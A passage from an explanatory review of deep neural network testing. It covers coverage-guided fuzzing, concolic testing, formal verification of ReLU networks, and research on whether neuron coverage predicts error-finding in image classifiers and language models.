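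The relation is also less useful when the altered picture is unrealistic. DeepTest made its fog and rain with image-editing filters, and *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports the criticism that such filters cannot simulate complex weather. DeepRoad generated its weather with a GAN instead. Adding DeepTest's fog and rain pictures to one network's training data reduced its mean squared error on other foggy pictures from 0.18 to 0.10, and on rainy ones from 0.13 to 0.07. Those test pictures were made with the same filters, so the result doesn't show that the network would do better in real fog.

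### FuzzInsight: seeds matter more than the criterion

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared the main choices in setting up a fuzzer. It combined seven coverage criteria with three ways of choosing the next input, on four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100). Each of the 84 configurations ran for 15,000 rounds. Unlike most earlier studies, *FuzzInsight* used every correctly classified test image as a seed.

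Vekariya and colleagues first measured how many seeds contributed at least one failure. With TensorFuzz's rule, which favours the newest inputs in the pool, only 7% did, because the fuzzer kept altering descendants of the same few images. DeepHunter's rule makes an input less likely to be picked each time the fuzzer uses it, and 65% of seeds contributed. But it counts uses separately for each input, so a seed with many descendants can still be altered many times. They therefore capped alterations at 100 per original seed, including alterations of its descendants, and 78% of seeds contributed. Compared with DeepHunter's rule, the cap raised the share from 65% to 83% on traffic signs, but on house numbers both rules reached about 48%.

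The running times differed far more. A run with latent space class dispersion, the fastest criterion, took about 128 minutes on average on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and k-multisection coverage took two days and four hours. K-multisection coverage is slow because the fuzzer has to track 1,500 sections for every neuron, while class dispersion needs only the average activations of each class in one layer. With class dispersion, the fuzzer keeps an altered image if its activations lie further from its class average than those of the image it came from.

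*FuzzInsight* uses the last layer, which has one neuron per class. Class dispersion, the criterion that takes the least computation, therefore uses only the class scores and ignores the hidden layers, which makes it closer to output-only testing than to structure-guided testing. It still raised the other coverage scores as much as criteria that track hidden neurons did. On CIFAR-100, fuzzing guided by class dispersion reached 79.8% k-multisection coverage, compared with 75.8% for fuzzing guided by k-multisection coverage itself.

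Vekariya and colleagues then retrained each network on failures found with one criterion and tested it on failures found with the others. The table gives the averages over all criteria.

| Dataset | Failures generated | Accuracy on failures before | Accuracy on failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 163,327 | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| SVHN | 261,509 | 7.1% | 68.6% |
| GTSRB | 190,984 | 1.1% | 77.9% |
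| CIFAR-100 | 923,289 | 0.4% | 85.4% |

The average gain was 77.5 percentage points and varied little with the choice of criterion. Accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.37 points on average and by up to about three points on traffic signs. The rule for choosing inputs mattered much more than the criterion. After retraining on failures found with TensorFuzz's rule, accuracy on the original images fell by 21 points on average and by 43 points on CIFAR-100.

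These gains are less impressive than they look. The starting accuracy is close to zero because the images are, by definition, ones the network got wrong. The failures used for testing came from the same seeds and kinds of change as those used for retraining, so many of them may be near-copies. The seeds were the test images themselves, so a retrained network had been trained on altered versions of most of the images later used to measure its "original" accuracy. This may have hidden some of the loss in accuracy.

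The fuzzer also did not limit pixel changes, because such limits rule out the fog, blur and lighting changes the researchers wanted. Some of the 923,289 CIFAR-100 failures (about 125 per seed) may therefore no longer show a recognisable object. Every configuration used a coverage criterion, so the study shows that the criteria are interchangeable but not that any of them works better than random changes with a sensible choice of seeds.

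### Solving for an input

Fuzzing can't guarantee that it will ever activate a particular neuron, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out. If a thousand random changes leave a neuron at zero, the tester doesn't know whether activating it is impossible or merely hard. For ReLU networks, a solver can sometimes determine which.

A ReLU neuron has only two modes, active and inactive. Once the tester fixes which neurons are active, called the activation pattern, every step of the calculation is a weighted sum, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. A network with one input x and two hidden neurons shows this:

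a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, 1 − x)

output = a − b

Neuron a is active when x is above 0.5, and neuron b is active when x is below 1. The two neurons have four possible patterns:

| Active neurons | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Where the output is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| b only | x ≤ 0.5 | x − 1 | nowhere |
| a and b | 0.5 < x < 1 | 3x − 2 | x > 2/3 |
| a only | x ≥ 1 | 2x − 1 | everywhere |
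| neither | none | – | – |

Suppose a tester wants an input that activates both neurons and makes the output positive. The conditions are 2x − 1 > 0, 1 − x > 0 and 3x − 2 > 0, and any x between 2/3 and 1 satisfies them. At x = 0.8, a is 0.6, b is 0.2 and the output is 0.4. If the tester instead wants an input that leaves both neurons inactive, the conditions x ≤ 0.5 and x ≥ 1 contradict each other, so the solver reports that no such input exists and the tester can stop looking.

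Real networks work the same way, with one equation and one inequality for every neuron. Finding an input that satisfies them is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of variables. The solver can also look for the solution closest to a seed if the distance can be expressed in linear terms, as the largest change to any single pixel can.

### Concolic testing

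A large network has far too many patterns to try each one with a solver. Concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", uses a real input to choose the pattern. For ordinary software, the tester runs the program on a concrete input, records which way each condition went, and uses a solver to find an input that makes one of those conditions go the other way.

Suppose a program crashes only if x > 10 and y = 2x. A run with x = 3 and y = 1 fails the first condition, so the solver looks for values with x > 10 and returns, say, x = 11 and y = 1. These values fail the second condition, so the solver looks for values that meet both conditions and returns x = 11 and y = 22, which crash the program. Random testing would almost never produce the right value of y. A solver could find the number 0xdeadbeef in *DeepXplore*'s example just as easily.

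*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* applies this to networks with a tool called DeepConcolic. For neuron coverage, the tool repeats these steps:

1. Run the existing tests and list the neurons that none of them activates.
2. Pick the neuron and the test that come closest to activation, judged by the neuron's sum before the ReLU.
3. Have a solver find the nearest input that activates this neuron while every neuron in the earlier layers stays in the same mode as before.
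4. Add the new input to the test suite if it is close enough to an image with a known label.

In step 2, the tool rescales each layer because the layers' sums have different ranges. For example, a sum of −1 in a layer where sums go down to −10 is further from activation, relative to that layer's range, than a sum of −2 in a layer where sums go down to −100.

In the small network above, the seed x = 0.2 gives neuron a a sum of −0.6, so the neuron is inactive and its gradient is zero. DeepXplore's coverage term would therefore give no direction for changing x. A solver given the constraint that the sum be at least 0.01 returns x = 0.505 at once.

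If step 3 has no solution, the neuron can't activate while the earlier layers keep their current pattern, but it might activate under a different one. To prove that a neuron in a deep layer can never activate, the tester would have to rule out every pattern of the layers before it.

DeepConcolic reached higher neuron coverage than DeepXplore. Starting from a single image, it activated 97.6% of the neurons in a digit-recognition network with a limit on how much any pixel could change, and 95.9% with a limit on how many pixels could change. DeepXplore reached 81% to 83%, depending on the kind of change. On CIFAR-10, DeepConcolic reached 85.0% and 98.6% under the same two limits, and DeepXplore reached 78% to 83%. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic ran with a time limit of 12 hours.

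Few of the new tests exposed errors. When the limit was on the largest change to any pixel, 13.9% of the neuron coverage tests on digits and 0.8% of those on CIFAR-10 were adversarial examples. Some of the digits had partly reversed colours, with black turning towards white, which may help explain why the validator Dola and colleagues later built rejected all of DeepConcolic's images.

DeepConcolic can also target the criteria adapted from avionics software, in which a change in one neuron must switch a neuron in the next layer while the other neurons in the first neuron's layer stay the same. The solver looks for an input that produces the seed's activation pattern with only those two neurons reversed. This takes far more computation than neuron coverage, because two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons form 10,000 pairs, and each may need its own solution. In the experiments, DeepConcolic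 started from 1,000 images and tested only some of the neurons. At most 0.4% of the resulting tests were adversarial examples.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* adds that researchers had tried the avionics criteria only on fairly small networks, and that the criteria assume plain layers in which every neuron connects to the next layer. They don't carry over directly to recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in, or to networks with attention, which modern language models use. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues still consider concolic testing limited because it focuses on whether single neurons are active, which they see as a shallow picture of what a network does.

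### Proving that a region contains no error

Concolic testing finds particular inputs, whereas formal verification is meant to prove that no input in a region causes an error, for example that no image within a given perturbation budget of a seed changes the network's answer. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) stresses that covering more of a network can raise confidence in it, but only verification gives a guarantee.

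In the small network, suppose a positive output is correct for every x between 0.8 and 1.2. This region contains two patterns. Up to x = 1, the output is 3x − 2, which is at least 0.4. From x = 1 on, it is 2x − 1, which is at least 1. Both are positive, so the region contains no error. For x between 0.6 and 0.9, the check fails because the output at 0.6 is −0.2, and the verifier returns x = 0.6 as a counterexample.

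This method checks every pattern in the region, and the number of patterns can double with each extra neuron. Ten ReLU neurons have up to 1,024 patterns, and 300 have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Fewer patterns can occur when the network has few inputs. With one input and one hidden layer, each neuron switches at most once as x increases, so n neurons have at most n + 1 patterns. This is why the example above has three patterns instead of four. With two inputs, 100 neurons in one layer have at most 5,051 patterns. But an image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and all 2ⁿ patterns may occur when there are at least as many inputs as neurons in the layer.

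Verifiers therefore try to avoid listing patterns. One way, called abstract interpretation, is to compute bounds. Suppose the task is to prove that a + b stays below 1.3 when x is between 0.5 and 1. Here a is at most 1 and b is at most 0.5, so their sum is at most 1.5, which is too loose to prove the claim. The true maximum is only 1, because a and b never reach their highest values at the same x. Splitting the range at 0.75 gives bounds of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the lower half and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for the upper half, which proves the claim. Loose bounds cause false alarms, which the verifier can remove only by splitting the range further.

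In 2018, *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* put the limit for verifiers based on constraint solvers at hundreds of neurons. Verifiers have since handled much larger networks, mainly by combining fast bounds with splitting. The number of neurons is also a poor guide to difficulty, because only neurons that can switch within the region add patterns, and in a small region most may stay in one mode. If 20 of a network's 94,059 neurons can switch, there are at most about a million patterns to check, and if 60 can, there are up to about 10¹⁸. Enlarging the region lets more neurons switch, so a verifier that succeeds with a tiny perturbation budget may fail with a slightly larger one on the same network.

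A verified region around a seed has the same limits as a perturbation budget in an output-only search. The proof shows that the network's answer doesn't change within the region, so if the network mislabels the seed, the proof guarantees the same wrong label throughout. It doesn't cover inputs outside the region.

Even inside the region, the proof may not hold for the software that runs. Odena and Goodfellow note that Reluplex, an early verifier, treats a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round results. A proof that the output is always above zero by a tiny margin may therefore fail on a real machine, and such a proof does not cover rounding errors like those TensorFuzz found in the 16-bit digit readers.

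## Whether tests that cover more of a network find more errors

Structure-guided testing is based on the assumption that a test suite that exercises more of a network's internal parts will reveal more of its errors. The assumption comes from ordinary software, and Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. Developers write tests to raise code coverage, the tests expose bugs, and the developers fix them, so quality rises with coverage. For a network, retraining on the failures replaces bug fixing. Tests with higher coverage should therefore find more errors, and retraining on them should give a better network.

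### What a fair comparison needs

Some early results were consistent with the assumption that tests covering more of a network find more errors. Ma and colleagues found that adding adversarial examples to a test suite raised its coverage. Xie and colleagues used DeepHunter's tests to compare a better and a worse version of the same network, and the tests mostly ranked the two correctly. Neither result shows that coverage made the tests useful.

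One problem is that enlarging a test suite can raise coverage even when the added tests aren't designed to cause errors. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* with a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. A suite of 5,000 test images reached 58.53% k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised coverage to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.50%.

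A fair comparison tests one network with many suites of equal size but different coverage, and checks whether the suites with higher coverage find more errors. It should count faults as well as failures, since thousands of failures can share a cause. The tests should also be valid inputs, and some suites should come from the same generator without coverage guidance.

Researchers usually summarise such comparisons with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1. Kendall's coefficient, for example, looks at every pair of suites:

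τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose four suites have coverage of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% and find 5, 9, 7 and 12 faults. The suite with more coverage finds more faults in five of the six pairs and fewer in the other, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Harel-Canada and colleagues call a coefficient strong if it is at least 0.7, moderate if it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and weak if it is lower.

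### Suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues built suites of 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs by mixing ordinary test inputs with adversarial examples in random proportions. They made 500 suites for each size and method of attack. They did this for nine combinations of network and dataset, including steering networks and a network that recognises spoken words. They then correlated coverage with the share of adversarial examples in a suite and with the share of inputs that the network got wrong.

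The five criteria based on neurons (neuron coverage, k-multisection, boundary, strong activation and top-k coverage) generally did not have even a moderate positive correlation with either share. Strong activation coverage, which counts neurons whose activation exceeds its maximum in training, did best of the five. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better, with at least a moderate positive correlation for more than half of the combinations.

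The result for surprise is weaker than it seems, because the suites differed mainly in how many adversarial examples they contained, and Kim, Feldt and Yoo had shown that surprise can separate adversarial examples from ordinary inputs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that surprise recognises unfamiliar inputs than that it finds different faults. Chen and colleagues also had no general rule for setting the range of surprise values, so they used the lowest and highest values among each network's test inputs. They describe the measure's parameters as unfriendly and its performance as unstable.

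Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, had already suggested why adversarial examples are poor evidence that coverage helps find errors. Criteria such as k-multisection coverage divide a network's possible activations into a very large number of small regions. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while ordinary inputs were very sparse. If adversarial examples are everywhere, a search for wrong answers will find them whichever regions it visits. They concluded that earlier tools probably succeeded because they searched for wrong answers, not because they reached high coverage.

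### Adding a coverage term to an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption by changing two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, so that they also raised neuron coverage. For Carlini–Wagner, the new objective is to minimise

α · L + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ over layers of D(activations, uniform)

Here L is the attack's error term, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change to the image, and α and λ are weights. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a layer's activations are from being equal. If a layer's four neurons account for 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of its total activation, the divergence is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.25) + 3 · 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.25), or about 0.45. If each neuron accounts for 25%, it is zero. Lowering D spreads activation over more neurons, so more exceed the threshold.

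The researchers ran both attacks on eight networks: four digit readers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two steering networks, with 478 to 563,210 neurons each. They set λ to zero or to powers of ten from 1 to 100,000, and applied the term to one layer at a time or to several. For each configuration they altered 100 images, chosen evenly from all classes, which gave 2,095 test suites. At a threshold of 0.2, the altered images had on average 17% higher coverage than the originals, in relative terms.

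They then measured how coverage correlated with three properties of a suite: the share of its images that the network got wrong, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. Eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds gave 64 correlations each for the first and third properties. For naturalness, they used four networks and two measures, which also gave 64.

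| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The only two strong positive correlations between coverage and defects found, 0.76 and 0.75, came from a ten-layer digit-recognition network under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The same network at the same thresholds gave −0.16 and −0.10 under the PGD attack. A 56-layer ResNet was more consistent, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.59 under both attacks at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. Eight of the 64 correlations have no value, possibly because the attack succeeded equally often in every test suite, leaving no variation to correlate with coverage. The remaining results were mostly weak, and the average over the networks was close to zero at every threshold above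 0.

The coverage term also made the attacks less successful. They changed the network's answer for 65% of images on average with λ = 0, 53% with λ = 1 and 35% with λ = 100,000. Some decline is expected, since an attack that must also even out the activations can do less to lower the network's confidence. DeepXplore likewise found fewer failures with its coverage term on. These results are evidence against using neuron coverage as an objective when the aim is to find as many failures as possible, but they don't show how many different faults the tests found.

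### Less natural images and lopsided answers

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with two scores designed for image generators. The Inception Score is high when a separate network recognises each image clearly and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals, and is lower when the two sets are more alike. They left out the digit-reading networks because both scores were developed for photographs.

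In one comparison, a test suite with 29% coverage had a distance of 0.10 from the original images, while a suite with 33% coverage had a distance of 2.96 and visibly noisier images. The researchers write that raising coverage "invariably" increases this distance, but in 8 of the 32 cases in their table, distance fell as coverage rose. Seven of these relationships were weak, and one was just above the threshold for moderate. More than half of the PGD results for naturalness were not statistically significant, partly because the perturbation budget kept all the images close to the originals. Overall, images still tended to be less natural as coverage rose.

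The spread of answers matters because a test suite should make a network produce all its possible answers. The researchers measured it with Pielou's evenness, a score that ecologists use for the balance between species:

evenness = −Σ pₖ · ln pₖ / ln C

Here pₖ is the share of inputs that the network assigns to class k, and C is the number of classes. The evenness is 0 if the network gives the same answer to every input and 1 if it gives every answer equally often.

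Raising coverage can make a network's predictions less evenly spread across classes, because some classes activate more neurons than others. In one digit-recognition network, images of 8s had some of the highest coverage across the activation thresholds. After 300 correctly classified digits, 30 of each, were altered to raise coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of them as 8s. An attack can thus raise coverage by altering digits so that the network is more likely to classify them as 8s.

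Higher coverage went with a slightly more even spread more often than with a less even one. About twice as many correlations were positive as negative, though only three were strongly positive. The digit experiment shows how coverage guidance can distort a test suite, but the correlations do not show that this happens generally, and the average effect on evenness was small.

Harel-Canada and colleagues repeated the analysis with tests from DeepXplore and DeepTest to check whether their own method had caused the earlier results. None of the correlations for DeepXplore was strong enough to support the assumption, and only one for DeepTest was, the one for the spread of answers. Many of the road pictures the two tools produced were completely white.

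### Coverage and the quality of the network

Other studies examined whether networks with higher coverage, or networks retrained on high-coverage tests, are more robust. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on the examples from each attack, for a total of 100 networks. The study took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

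The study measured robustness with the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score estimates a lower limit on the size of the smallest input change that could alter the network's answer, so a higher score is better. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the network's output can change as the input changes. Neuron coverage had a Kendall correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER scores and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between a coverage criterion and robustness was a weak one between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

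This part of the study is seriously limited as a test of the assumption because Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network trained on a dataset. The differences in coverage therefore came from the networks and not from the tests. A robust network may activate fewer neurons on the same images, but that would not mean that covering more of that network is useless.

For each network, Dong and colleagues measured how much adversarial examples raised the test suite's coverage and how much retraining on such examples improved robustness. The two gains were not correlated for any coverage criterion, except for a negative correlation for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. They tentatively suggest that this is because retraining can change weights throughout the network and produce something close to a new model, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug by correcting one line leaves the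 rest of the program alone.

Yan and colleagues also retrained networks, using eight models and three datasets. They generated tests with DeepXplore, DeepGauge's criteria, DeepHunter and surprise adequacy, and compared them with tests from PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Accuracy on adversarial examples did not rise steadily as the coverage of the training set increased. The coverage-guided tools also usually made larger and more visible changes to the inputs than the gradient attacks did. Retraining on coverage-guided tests protected a network against the kind of change used to make those tests but not against PGD, while retraining on PGD examples protected it against PGD but not against the coverage-guided changes.

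Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated this work with a larger network and a fourth dataset of satellite images. Like Yan and colleagues, they found no steady improvement in any measure of quality as coverage rose. They then tested coverage more directly. Over several rounds, they altered training images with DeepHunter's transformations, kept those that the network misclassified, and retrained it. One version kept only failures that raised coverage, and the other kept only failures that did not.

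If coverage identifies better tests, the networks retrained on coverage-raising failures should have performed better. On 11 measures of quality, the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. A large benefit from coverage-raising failures is therefore unlikely, though an experiment of this size could miss a small one.

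Yang and colleagues also found that PGD and the simpler one-step attack it builds on produced more failures than DeepHunter, with a p-value below 0.001. Yet training on gradient-based examples made the networks slightly worse on DeepHunter's tests, even when the researchers limited DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast, noise and single pixels, without rotation or blurring. The two kinds of tool therefore seem to find different errors, so a tester may have reason to run both. But coverage may not explain the difference, because DeepHunter also chooses its changes at random, and a version not guided by coverage might find the same errors.

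### Counting faults, and measuring the variety of inputs

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether suites with higher coverage find more distinct faults, which they counted using their method of grouping similar failures. They used only ordinary test images, so their results do not depend on an attack. For each of six combinations of network and dataset, they drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and correlated the suites' coverage with the number of faults they found.

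They also tested an alternative that does not need the tested network at all. It measures how varied the images are, on the reasoning that two nearly identical images will rarely reveal two different faults. A separate network, VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. The researchers rescale each feature to lie between 0 and 1 and collect the lists as the rows of a matrix V. The geometric diversity of the suite is

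G = det(V · Vᵀ)

where Vᵀ is V with rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant. G equals the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. With two images and two features, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square, and G = 1. The rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) point in more similar directions, and G = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Two identical images give zero, so the researchers removed duplicates first. They also used the logarithm of G because the determinant of a large matrix can exceed what a computer can store.

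To check that geometric diversity works as a measure, they started with suites of 100 images from one class and gradually replaced some with images from other classes. Geometric diversity rose each time they added a class. They dropped another measure, based on how well a computer can compress the images together, because it did not rise with each added class and took about an hour to compute for a single suite.

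Geometric diversity tracked faults more reliably than coverage did. Its correlation with the number of faults was between 0.25 and 0.39 at every suite size for the two MNIST networks, a network for pictures of clothes and a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network. On these networks, only about one in ten correlations between a coverage criterion and the number of faults was both positive and statistically significant. The criteria that did well also varied. Top-k coverage worked for three suite sizes on the CIFAR-10 network but for only one on the two MNIST networks combined. Coverage was also not correlated with the diversity of the images.

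These correlations with diversity are still low. A coefficient of 0.3 means that the ranking by diversity explains about 9% of the variation in the ranking by faults, and none of the correlations reaches the threshold of 0.7 that Harel-Canada and colleagues set for coverage. In this experiment, diversity is a better guide to faults than coverage, but it is not a good substitute for labelling the images and counting errors.

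The comparison may also favour diversity, because the study used VGG-16's features both to measure diversity and to group failures into faults. A varied suite might cover more groups only because both calculations use the same description of the images. To check for this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped all the test images, not just the failures, and counted how many groups each suite included. That count had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults, so general variety in the images does not seem to explain the result. However, the measures of diversity and faults still rely on the same features.

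Geometric diversity can also help testers choose which images to label. A determinantal point process picks each subset with a probability proportional to its determinant. In the example above, it would choose the pair with G = 1 about 2.8 times as often as the pair with G = 0.36. This needs only the images and a feature network, so a tester could use it without any access to the tested network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues did not test how well geometric diversity works for selecting or generating tests. They measured only whether the more diverse of their randomly sampled suites contained more faults.

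### Why coverage may be a poor guide

Pei and colleagues acknowledged that networks have no explicit branches. Yan and colleagues suggest that a network's behaviour may depend on the whole set of activations in a layer, rather than on whether single neurons are active. Harel-Canada and colleagues add that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, and cite a visualisation of one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. A test that activates this neuron with a cat leaves its response to cars untested, but the neuron still counts towards neuron coverage.

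Neuron coverage also doesn't measure which neurons are active together, so it could miss the clown in *DeepXplore*'s example. It can miss simpler inputs too. If one neuron in a driving network detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single picture with both objects covers both neurons, and a tester following the score would have no reason to add a picture with only a stop sign.

Code coverage is useful partly because inputs that run the same code tend to succeed or fail together, so checking one tells a tester something about the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that adversarial examples break this assumption for neural networks. In the toy network for road bends, the pair of readings 0.6 and 0.2 and the altered pair 0.3 and 0.35 both activate the first neuron and leave the second at zero, yet the network outputs "left" for one pair and "right" for the other. Testing one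 input from such a group therefore tells the tester little about the rest.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* reports that errors can also remain after neuron coverage reaches 100%. Finer criteria are harder to satisfy, but they have the problem that Li and colleagues describe, because adversarial examples turn up in almost any region they define.

The criteria also overlap, so one is less likely to succeed where the others fail. Dong and colleagues found positive correlations among neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and both kinds of surprise. Boundary and strong activation coverage were correlated mainly with each other. In 2026, FuzzInsight compared seven criteria and also found that they led to similar gains from retraining.

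### Replies to the critics

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective of a test generator, though they do not claim it is useless. They recommend searching for natural images that make the network fail and that produce varied answers. They also point out that code coverage has a similar problem. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes found that code coverage was not strongly correlated with a test suite's effectiveness, but developers still use it.

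Low coverage is informative even when high coverage isn't, including in ReLU networks. If the toy network's second neuron stays at zero in every test, the tests can't reveal that its weight of 3 is too large. The correlation studies don't contradict this, because they measured whether tests with more coverage find more errors, not whether errors go undetected when neurons stay idle. But a neuron may also be idle because it responds only to inputs that never occur.

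Supporters can also argue that coverage measures the variety of tests rather than their success. Lee and colleagues' results for VGG-19 provide some evidence for this, as the ranking by neuron coverage matched the ranking by the number of distinct wrong labels. But Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no link between coverage and variety in ordinary images. Both results may be right, because Lee and colleagues generated tests by activating chosen neurons, while Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew random samples, which probably differed much less in coverage.

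The answer also depends on how error-finding is measured. Harel-Canada and colleagues used an attack's success rate as the rate of finding defects. That rate counts failures, so a criterion gets no credit for finding different faults. In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues also distinguish coverage from the ability to find errors.

Coverage looked no better when Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted faults instead of failures, in the one large study to do so, but they did not generate any tests to raise coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues did generate such tests, but counted failures. Yang and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of coverage from that of the search, but they judged tests by the quality of the retrained networks. To answer the question directly, a study would need to run the same generator with and without coverage guidance, produce the same number of valid tests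 each time, and count the faults they find.

Researchers designed newer criteria, such as NLC and path coverage, to address the objection that single neurons are the wrong unit. Another newer criterion, DeepCon, described in a survey by Guo and colleagues, multiplies a neuron's output by the weight of its connection to the next layer and measures the share of these products above a threshold, so that an active neuron with a negligible effect on later layers no longer counts. Researchers have also begun to test the older criteria on language models, as in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), which first sorts the criteria by how much memory and computation they need.

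## Coverage in transformers and language models

Most of the coverage experiments so far used image classifiers. Language models are usually transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a list of numbers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part updates each token's list with information from other tokens, in amounts that depend on the text. The feed-forward part then passes each list separately through two ordinary layers of neurons. Some transformers, such as BERT, process a whole text at once, and developers mainly use them to sort texts into classes. Others, such as Llama, generate text one token at a time.

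### What changes in a transformer

Transformers can have far more neurons than the networks in earlier coverage studies. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) define neurons as the outputs of the attention part, before and after a final mixing step, and the outputs of both feed-forward layers. This gives the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights about 745,000 neurons, eight times as many as the largest network in the *DeepXplore* study. Criteria that compare neurons with one another need a lot of computing resources at this size. NLC uses the covariance of every pair of neurons in a layer, so one feed-forward layer of 11,008 neurons requires a table of 121 million numbers.

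Each neuron also has a separate activation for every token, so a text of 128 tokens produces about 95 million activations in this model. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activations over the tokens, much as researchers average a filter's output across an image. This saves a lot of computation but can hide a strong response to a single token. For example, a neuron with an activation of 10 on one of 20 tokens and 0 on the others has an average of 0.5, the same as a neuron with an activation of 0.5 on every token.

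Free-form output makes the oracle problem harder. A tester can compare a classifier's answer with a label, but a translation or summary has many acceptable wordings. For these tasks, Ren and colleagues use BLEU, which scores how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text. They treat a fall in BLEU as a sign of worse output, although a correct answer worded differently from the reference also lowers the score.

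A single neuron is also a poor unit of coverage if it responds to several unrelated patterns. This can happen because a network can represent more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern a direction, which is a particular mixture of activations. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents three patterns by the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron takes part in all three, and its activation is −0.5 for both B and C, so a tester who looked only at this neuron could not tell B from C.

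### The older criteria on language models

Ren and colleagues studied six transformers with between 12 million and 7 billion weights: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama and T5. Four of the tasks were classification: sorting news by topic, judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation. They measured neuron coverage at three thresholds, k-multisection coverage with three section counts, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, causal coverage and two versions of NLC, one of which changes its score only when a test raises it. This made 11 settings in total. They left out several other criteria, mostly because they needed too much computation.

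They first checked whether errors raise coverage. To 5,000 correctly classified texts, they added 5,000 adversarial versions that the model got wrong, and coverage rose on nearly every criterion. On Llama 2, one attack raised boundary coverage from 45.0% to 67.5%. They then replaced the adversarial texts with 5,000 "noise" texts, which were altered in ways that didn't change the model's answer. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" didn't affect the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did.

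The noise raised coverage almost as much as the errors did. Ren and colleagues report that errors raised it by only 0.32% more. The averages in their table suggest a slightly smaller difference, with a rise of 4.6 percentage points for noise and 4.8 for errors. Coverage therefore rose mainly because the texts were new.

Causal coverage did better than this average suggests. In the decoder-only models, which write text, it rose by 0.6 points with errors and 0.1 points with noise. The difference was smaller in the other two kinds of transformer (1.0 against 0.7 points, and 0.6 against 0.5), but it was statistically significant in all three. Causal coverage started at only about 2%, so its gains hardly affect an average over all criteria.

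Boundary coverage, the share of neurons' recorded limits that the tests exceed, has a different problem. The ordinary test texts alone scored 45% to 50%, compared with 2.8% and 8.6% in *DeepGauge*'s experiments on images. The recorded ranges may have come from too few texts, in which case almost any new text would raise the score. Ren and colleagues say they chose their sample sizes empirically and that the field has no established way to set them.

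The criteria were better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites of lightly altered copies of a small subset, one also containing 5,000 texts and the other larger. They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. This held in 26 of the 33 combinations of setting and model for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Most of the exceptions involved NLC or a threshold so low that coverage was almost complete. On BERT, for example, the original texts activated every neuron at a threshold of 0.25. The expected order comes from the NLC study, so Kim and colleagues' objection to it applies here too.

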